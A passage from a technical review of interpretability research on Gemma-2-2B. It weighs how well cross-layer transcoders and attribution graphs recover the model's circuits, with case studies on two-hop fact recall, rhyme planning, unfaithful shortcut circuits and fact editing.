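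The swap is weaker evidence about how much Gemma relies on this route under normal conditions. The steering was very strong and used negative activations, which a ReLU feature never has on its own. It was also a single swap, with no comparison to steering random features. The result doesn't rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin either. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in a Gemma-2-2B graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Some paths went through Texas features and then features that promote Austin, while "shortcut" paths led straight from Dallas to Austin. It is unclear whether that graph used PLTs or CLTs.

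The title of the probability plot in Hanna and colleagues' paper also uses this second wording, with "Fact:" in front, but the paper's text gives the wording that ends in "Dallas is". The numbers in the table may therefore come from the second wording. The two wordings mean the same thing, but anyone trying to reproduce the exact probabilities may need to try both.

### The linked graph uses PLTs

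A footnote in the paper's account of the Dallas experiment links to a Neuronpedia graph named gemma-fact-dallas-austin, but this graph doesn't appear to come from the CLT. The link lists 21 distinct features, all numbered below 16,384. The larger CLT has about 98,000 features per layer, so if the numbering is arbitrary, only about a sixth of its features should have numbers that low. The chance that all 21 would is about one in 22 quadrillion.

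Neuronpedia lists the graph under "GEMMASCOPE-TRANSCODER-16K", its name for the Gemma Scope PLTs. The numbers alone would also fit the smaller CLT, which has 16,384 features per layer, but the dates suggest that the graph uses the PLTs. Neuronpedia was already featuring Gemma graphs from the library's repository in June 2025, two months before the CLTs came out.

The linked graph is still useful evidence about Gemma because its annotations include a Texas supernode with six features, so the intermediate step also appears with PLTs. But the graph can't show which CLT features Hanna and colleagues steered, how they grouped them, or whether the CLT made the paths shorter. They may have linked to an older graph by mistake, or used PLTs for more of the example than the text suggests. They clearly state that the experiment used the 2.5M CLT, but readers can't check this from the link.

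Hanna and colleagues say they used PLTs for the paper's other case study. Gemma normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays") in Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value, the continuation switched to English. They note that they could also have used the CLTs, but this result is not evidence about the CLTs.

### A Dallas graph from the larger CLT

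Birardi and Paulo provide an independent check, which the footnote lacks. They generated a graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the 2.5M CLT and kept 1,182 features. They then measured each feature's activity on a few related prompts and used fixed rules to label the features. These rules placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, and features that promote "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". So the Texas step does appear with the larger CLT.

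The labels were also tested by swapping one state's features for another's, across all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when the swap used random features matched for number and layer, and 4.2% when it used features chosen for high influence in the graph. Attention was free to change during these tests.

This test is much larger than the single California swap and includes controls, which the swap lacked. But it provides less evidence about the Texas step, because a pair counted as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, at any of several strengths. Some combinations include features for the answer itself, and turning up Sacramento features could produce "Sacramento" without any reasoning about California. The controls were allowed a similar range of combinations and strengths, so the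 gap in success rates shows that the labels are meaningful, but not that the model reached every successful answer through the state.

Birardi and Paulo compare their Dallas graph with the human-annotated one from the footnote. Their graph has a replacement score of 0.53, and the human-annotated graph has 0.30. They present the comparison as a reference point for automatic grouping. However, the difference can't be attributed to the grouping method alone, because the two graphs use different transcoders and the automatic one groups 458 features while the human-annotated one has 21.

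### Using the CLTs on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's feature pages for the larger CLT use one name per layer, from "0-clt-hp" to "25-clt-hp". Hanna and Piotrowski's release page labels the features "Resid Mid - 98k". "Resid Mid" refers to the point between a layer's attention and MLP, where the encoder takes its input.

A feature page gives a label written by a language model, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and how often it fires. Neuronpedia labels feature 45486 in the first layer as "layer". The feature promotes endings such as "ed", which would make "layered", and suppresses a second "layer". It fires on 0.015% of tokens. The pages draw on a sample of 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so this feature would fire around 315 times. Much rarer features may have too few examples for a reliable label.

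The site's graph generator also accepts the CLTs. Neuronpedia's *fall update*, from November 2025, introduced a "Remix" button that reruns a Gemma-2-2B graph with a new prompt or a different set of transcoders. Users can switch between the Gemma Scope PLTs and the CLTs to see how much a graph depends on the choice. The instructions for Neuronpedia's *graph server* include a command for running it with the 2.5M CLT, so others can host the service themselves.

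Neuronpedia has supported steering from its graphs since August 2025. In a demonstration on the Dallas prompt, Lin suppressed the "capital" step and got "Texas", then suppressed the Texas step and got "Albany", the capital of New York. The second result fits the idea of separate steps, since the model still output a state capital without the Texas step. But Lin probably used the featured PLT graph, so the demonstration shouldn't count as a second CLT replication.

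### Hardware

Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for tracing circuits in Gemma-2-2B, and the free GPUs on Google Colab are enough. This probably assumes the Gemma Scope PLTs, which the library's introductory examples load. The CLTs need more, as the sizes of the weights suggest:

| Transcoders | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope PLTs, 16K per layer | 2 GB | 2 GB |
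| CLT, 426K features | 2 GB | 26.5 GB |
| CLT, 2.5M features | 11.8 GB | 159 GB |

These figures are calculated at two bytes per parameter, and Gemma takes another 5.2 GB. With the decoders on disk, the smaller CLT should need little more GPU memory than the PLTs. The larger one would exceed 15 GB before any computation starts, unless the user also turns on lazy loading for the encoders. Either way, the disk has to hold the full set.

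Friedman and Song ran the smaller CLT on one 48 GB GPU and used about 96 GB of system memory to load it. This is more than the minimum needed to run the CLT, because their work also included fine-tuning it. Once everything had loaded, they ran 154,345 steering interventions in 10.3 GPU-hours, or about a quarter of a second each. Readers who only want to trace a few short prompts can use Neuronpedia, which doesn't require their own GPU.

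### What frozen attention and error nodes hide

Because the method freezes attention, the Dallas graph can't show why attention at "is", where Gemma predicts the next word, focused on "Dallas". A feature that mainly affects where attention goes may also look unimportant or be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected this had happened with an acronym prompt beginning "The National Digital Analytics Group", where the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer.

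Other tools address this gap without adding attention to the Gemma CLTs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that cause attention in Gemma-2-2B, using nearly the same Dallas prompt as one of its examples. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Neuronpedia graphs that combine transcoders with sparse features for attention. It also uses Dallas as an example, but with Qwen3-1.7B.

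Error nodes are a separate problem because an explanation has to stop at them. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so common that they block the important circuits.

Error nodes can also make a graph look better than it is, because they make the graph match the model's output however little the features explain. Friedman and Song saw a related effect when they edited single facts in Gemma, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and traced the edited model with the original 426K CLT. The replacement score on the edited prompts fell by about 0.3, but completeness, which counts only each node's immediate inputs, fell by only 0.06. Friedman and Song think the error nodes had absorbed what the CLT could no longer model.

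## Tests of what the traced circuits show

Most people would predict the Texas step in the Dallas example. It is less clear whether the Gemma CLTs can reproduce Anthropic's more surprising findings, or whether the circuits they produce are the ones Gemma uses.

### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines, which suggests that Haiku considered rhymes before it began the second line rather than only at the last word. Suppressing these features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem changed the ending, but only at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned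 word made Haiku end the line with it 70% of the time.

The evidence had gaps even for Haiku. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they didn't report how strongly they steered.

### The same test on Gemma

Jacopin tried this on small open models, using four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme. In the main Gemma example, the third line ends in "about", and the intervention is meant to make the fourth end in "around".

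Jacopin looked for features whose decoder vectors promote recognisable English words and grouped them by sound with a pronouncing dictionary. The 426K CLT had 287 such features. The intervention subtracts the decoder vectors of features for the natural rhyme and adds those of one feature for the new rhyme at a single token. Jacopin repeated this at each token in the prompt, using eight strengths from 0.5 to 100.

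Without steering, Gemma gave "around" a probability of about 5 in 100 million. At the best steering strength, the probability rose to 0.48, but only when Jacopin steered the last token before the rhyme. Steering any of the three newlines had no effect.

The 2.5M CLT gave the same pattern across 264 combinations of a prompt and an alternative rhyme. In 132 of them, steering at the best position, which was always the last token, raised the injected word's probability to more than ten times its typical level across positions. Steering at the newline raised it to at most 1.3 times the typical level. But the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 16 combinations.

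The location of the rhyme feature's effect is weak evidence by itself, because the last token feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. When Jacopin injected ten random features from the 426K CLT, each also had its largest effect at the last token, raising the probability of the word it promotes most. None of those words rose above a probability of 4 in a million, so the rhyme feature's effect is unusual in size but not in location.

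None of the steered features was active at the last token before steering, so "suppressing" them meant subtracting something Gemma wasn't producing. The experiment shows that the CLT's decoder vectors can push Gemma towards a chosen word, but not that Gemma uses those features to rhyme.

### Letting Gemma write the whole line

A prompt missing only one word can't test planning, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline after the poem's third line, steered at that point, and let Gemma write the fourth line. With the 426K CLT, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," kept the original rhyme.

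The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but a line that starts with "around" and repeats it at the end counts as a success. Without the lines that contain "around", the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the results, but the result for the 2.5M CLT doesn't depend on it, because no line ended in the injected rhyme with or without steering.

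These newline results are weaker than they look because the injected features are late in the model. Gemma's last layer is 25, counting from 0. The "around" feature is at layer 22, so only three layers of attention remain to carry its effect from the newline to later words. The feature injected with the 2.5M CLT is at layer 25, with no attention after it. It can change the word right after the newline, but it can affect the rhyme only through that word.

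Jacopin's best evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't use a transcoder. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme, and copied the residual stream at the newline, at every layer, from one poem into the other. If Gemma stored its plan at the newline, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

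Only 357 of Gemma's 1,260 unmodified lines rhymed as they should, so even a perfect transfer might have changed only a few hundred lines. The actual number, 11, is still far lower.

Jacopin presents these results as a boundary condition rather than a refutation. Haiku is, by Jacopin's estimate, hundreds of times larger than Gemma-2-2B and could plan in a way that Gemma doesn't.

### The missing attribution graphs

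Anthropic found its planning features by tracing backwards from the rhyme word. Jacopin searched decoder vectors instead, explaining that "no attribution-graph tooling exists for these open CLTs at consumer scale". This method favours features that promote a word immediately.

That claim is too strong. The circuit-tracer library supports these CLTs, and Jacopin used it to check the new software. Friedman and Song computed attribution graphs with the 426K CLT on a 48 GB GPU. Jacopin's 16 GB card may still be enough for short prompts if the decoders are kept on disk, and Neuronpedia's graph generator is another option.

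The closest replication, tracing a rhyme in Gemma back from the rhyme word, was feasible. Given the copying test, the resulting graph would be unlikely to show an important plan at the newline, but it might show where Gemma does get the rhyme, such as from the last word of the previous line.

### Planning in other open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also shape the words leading up to that word, which they call backward planning.

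One simple test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made correct "an" answers less likely. Multiplying those features by five helped the 4B and 8B models on cases they had got wrong.

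The results for rhymes were more mixed. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8B and 14B models. But the rest of the second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning, and that both abilities grow with scale.

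Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen's work as a reproduction with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but Hanna and Ameisen say they used per-layer transcoders. Their results support the idea that small models plan less, but are not evidence of how well CLTs detect planning.

Scale is not the whole explanation either. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a copying test like Jacopin's on 14 models, with five pairs of prompts for each. Only the largest Gemma 3 model depended on the newline:

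| Model | Source | Change at the end of the first line or at the newline | New rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Jacopin | Copied residual stream | 0.9% (0.3% without) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ma and Rui | Copied residual stream | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ma and Rui | Copied residual stream | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Ma and Rui | Copied residual stream | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ma and Rui | Copied residual stream | 7% |
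| Qwen3-14B | Hanna and Ameisen | Steered rhyme features | about 40% |

The two Qwen3-14B results may differ because "the end of the first line" can include its last word. When Ma and Rui changed that word's token instead of the newline, they got the new rhyme 63% of the time.

The coming rhyme could often be read from the newline, even in models that did not use it there. Finding a rhyme feature active at a newline would therefore not show that a model was planning the rhyme unless an intervention showed that the model used the feature. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried almost all of the effect, and replacing MLP outputs did nothing. Because CLT graphs freeze attention, they would not explain why the rhyme reached the newline.

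Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, appear to disagree, since they report implicit planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as planning. According to Ma and Rui, most of the models in that study kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line, which Maar and colleagues still count as planning. However, Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes at the newline in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where they also found a feature for "-ight" rhymes active. The newline mechanism may therefore appear between 2 and 9 billion parameters in the Gemma 2 family, though its absence from Gemma-3-12B makes any simple size threshold doubtful.

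### How a CLT can leave out a step

A negative result on poetry could reflect Gemma's limits. A more serious worry is that a CLT might skip a step the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a tiny hand-built network. Lange and colleagues also made the argument on LessWrong.

The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the pairs:

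$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Its second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i = 1$. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ drops to 0 and so does $i$. The second layer uses only the first layer's outputs.

A CLT can skip this second step. A first-layer feature with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ fires on only one of the 16 possible inputs, (1, −1, 1, −1). One of its decoders can write $e$ and $g$ for the first layer, and another can write $i$ for the second. Similar features can cover the other three inputs for which the answer is yes.

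Lange and colleagues trained a CLT that learned a solution of this kind. It reproduced every output perfectly with eight first-layer features and none in the second layer, so its circuit runs straight from the inputs to the answer. But in the real network, removing the second layer's neuron or cutting the link between the layers destroys the answer. A PLT trained on the same network did learn the second step.

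The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature has an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, the tanh penalty (with its constant set to 1) is 0.76. A second decoder vector of the same length increases the concatenated length to only $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty to 0.89. Using a separate feature at the later layer would add 0.76 to the penalty instead of 0.13. This reduction is useful when the two layers respond to the same information, but it is just as large when the later layer does something new.

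### Does this happen in Gemma?

Lange and colleagues compared the Gemma CLT, which they call CLT-HP, with the Gemma Scope PLTs on several dozen prompts. The name matches Neuronpedia's name for the 2.5M set. Almost all of the CLT's positive contribution to the predicted word came from features in the first two layers, while the PLTs' contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers.

Some of this is what a CLT should do, since a feature that replaces many later duplicates will be at an early layer. The researchers' GPT-2 comparison is better controlled than a comparison of the two Gemma sets, because they trained both kinds of transcoder with matching settings. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the PLTs showed no such imbalance. Not all CLTs favour the first layer, though. Extra decoders carry no penalty in the CLTs that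 Zhuo and colleagues trained by choosing features across layers, and there the active features moved towards the middle of the model.

A case study on Gemma gives a more concrete reason for concern. In the MIT software license, the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" come before "sell". The PLT graph had features for words related to selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering the verb features changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The verb features also fired in 11 of 20 new texts with verb lists and in none of 20 controls. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and made the whole phrase look memorised.

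The steering results suggest that the verb features affect Gemma's output. Still, Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's circuit for this phrase might be correct and the PLTs' circuits wrong, because nobody knows the true circuit. The larger CLT did show Texas between Dallas and Austin, so CLTs don't lose every middle step.

In one of several objections to the forum version, a reader asked to see the toy CLT give wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, arguing that a false circuit matters only if it leads to false predictions. The example feature above shows how this could happen. For the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but the shortcut feature and its three counterparts are all 0, so together they predict $i = 0$. Lange and colleagues liked the idea of testing real models this way, but replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently,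 as two methods of multiplication do.

Another reader thought the license example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The reply was that training makes such misses likely. The researchers would prefer to fix this by penalising each decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount. They had not tried it, but a commenter who had trained CLTs for Qwen3 with a similar penalty saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

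### Lookup tables in place of geometry

A CLT can also replace one general method with many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues describe how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, using addition as an example. Earlier research suggests that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. In a simplified version, the last digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle. Adding 7 and 5 means turning 252 degrees and then another 180, which ends at 72 degrees, the position of 2.

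Attribution graphs tend to show a lookup table instead. A feature might fire when one number ends in 7 and the other in 5, and promote answers ending in 2. Both accounts give the right digit, but only the circle explains why the same method works for other pairs. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP outputs, but not for preserving the circle. The problem is harder to notice in a graph of one prompt, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

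Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found something similar with a CLT for GPT-2. The task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that favour later years across many different starting years. Some CLT features were much narrower, including one that affected the answer only for starting years between 06 and 14. Goodfire considers the features meaningful but notes that they split the computation differently from the neurons. Neither result comes from the Gemma CLTs, but those are also trained for sparse reconstruction, so the same caution applies.

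### Locating a fact by changing it

Friedman and Song use the 426K CLT to find the features involved in a particular fact. Their method, Circuit-Diff, changes facts in the model with an existing technique called MEMIT, like the edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trace the same prompt before and after an edit and look for features that appear or disappear. Chen and colleagues' pruning method instead compares two prompts in one model.

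The raw comparison is almost useless because, across 500 edits, 94% of the feature nodes in the typical edited graph counted as new. To filter them, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on related prompts whose answers should have stayed the same, such as prompts about other places in Paris. They kept only nodes whose activations changed more than those of 99% of the nodes on those prompts. This left 14% of nodes on the new side and 3% on the old side.

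In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared include one that fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another that fires on the French Revolution. The new features include ones for Caesar and the legions, the popes, and Romulus and Remus. The method also detects side effects of the editing. One feature with no clear meaning ranked highly in 12 of 25 edits, most of them on unrelated facts.

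To test whether the selected features matter, Friedman and Song changed the top 5% together in the unedited model, across 24 edits. They compared this with changing the same number of features chosen simply for their influence in the graph:

| Effect on the answer's score | Circuit-Diff | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the new answer, unfiltered | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raising the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
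| Lowering the old answer, unfiltered | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lowering the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

These figures use the best steering strength and range of layers for each set, so they are optimistic for both methods. Circuit-Diff is clearly better at finding features that produce the new answer. But MEMIT added that answer by editing the model, and it may not store a fact the way Gemma's original training did. The old answer is better evidence of how Gemma stores what it learned, and for that answer an ordinary influence ranking does as well as Circuit-Diff or better.
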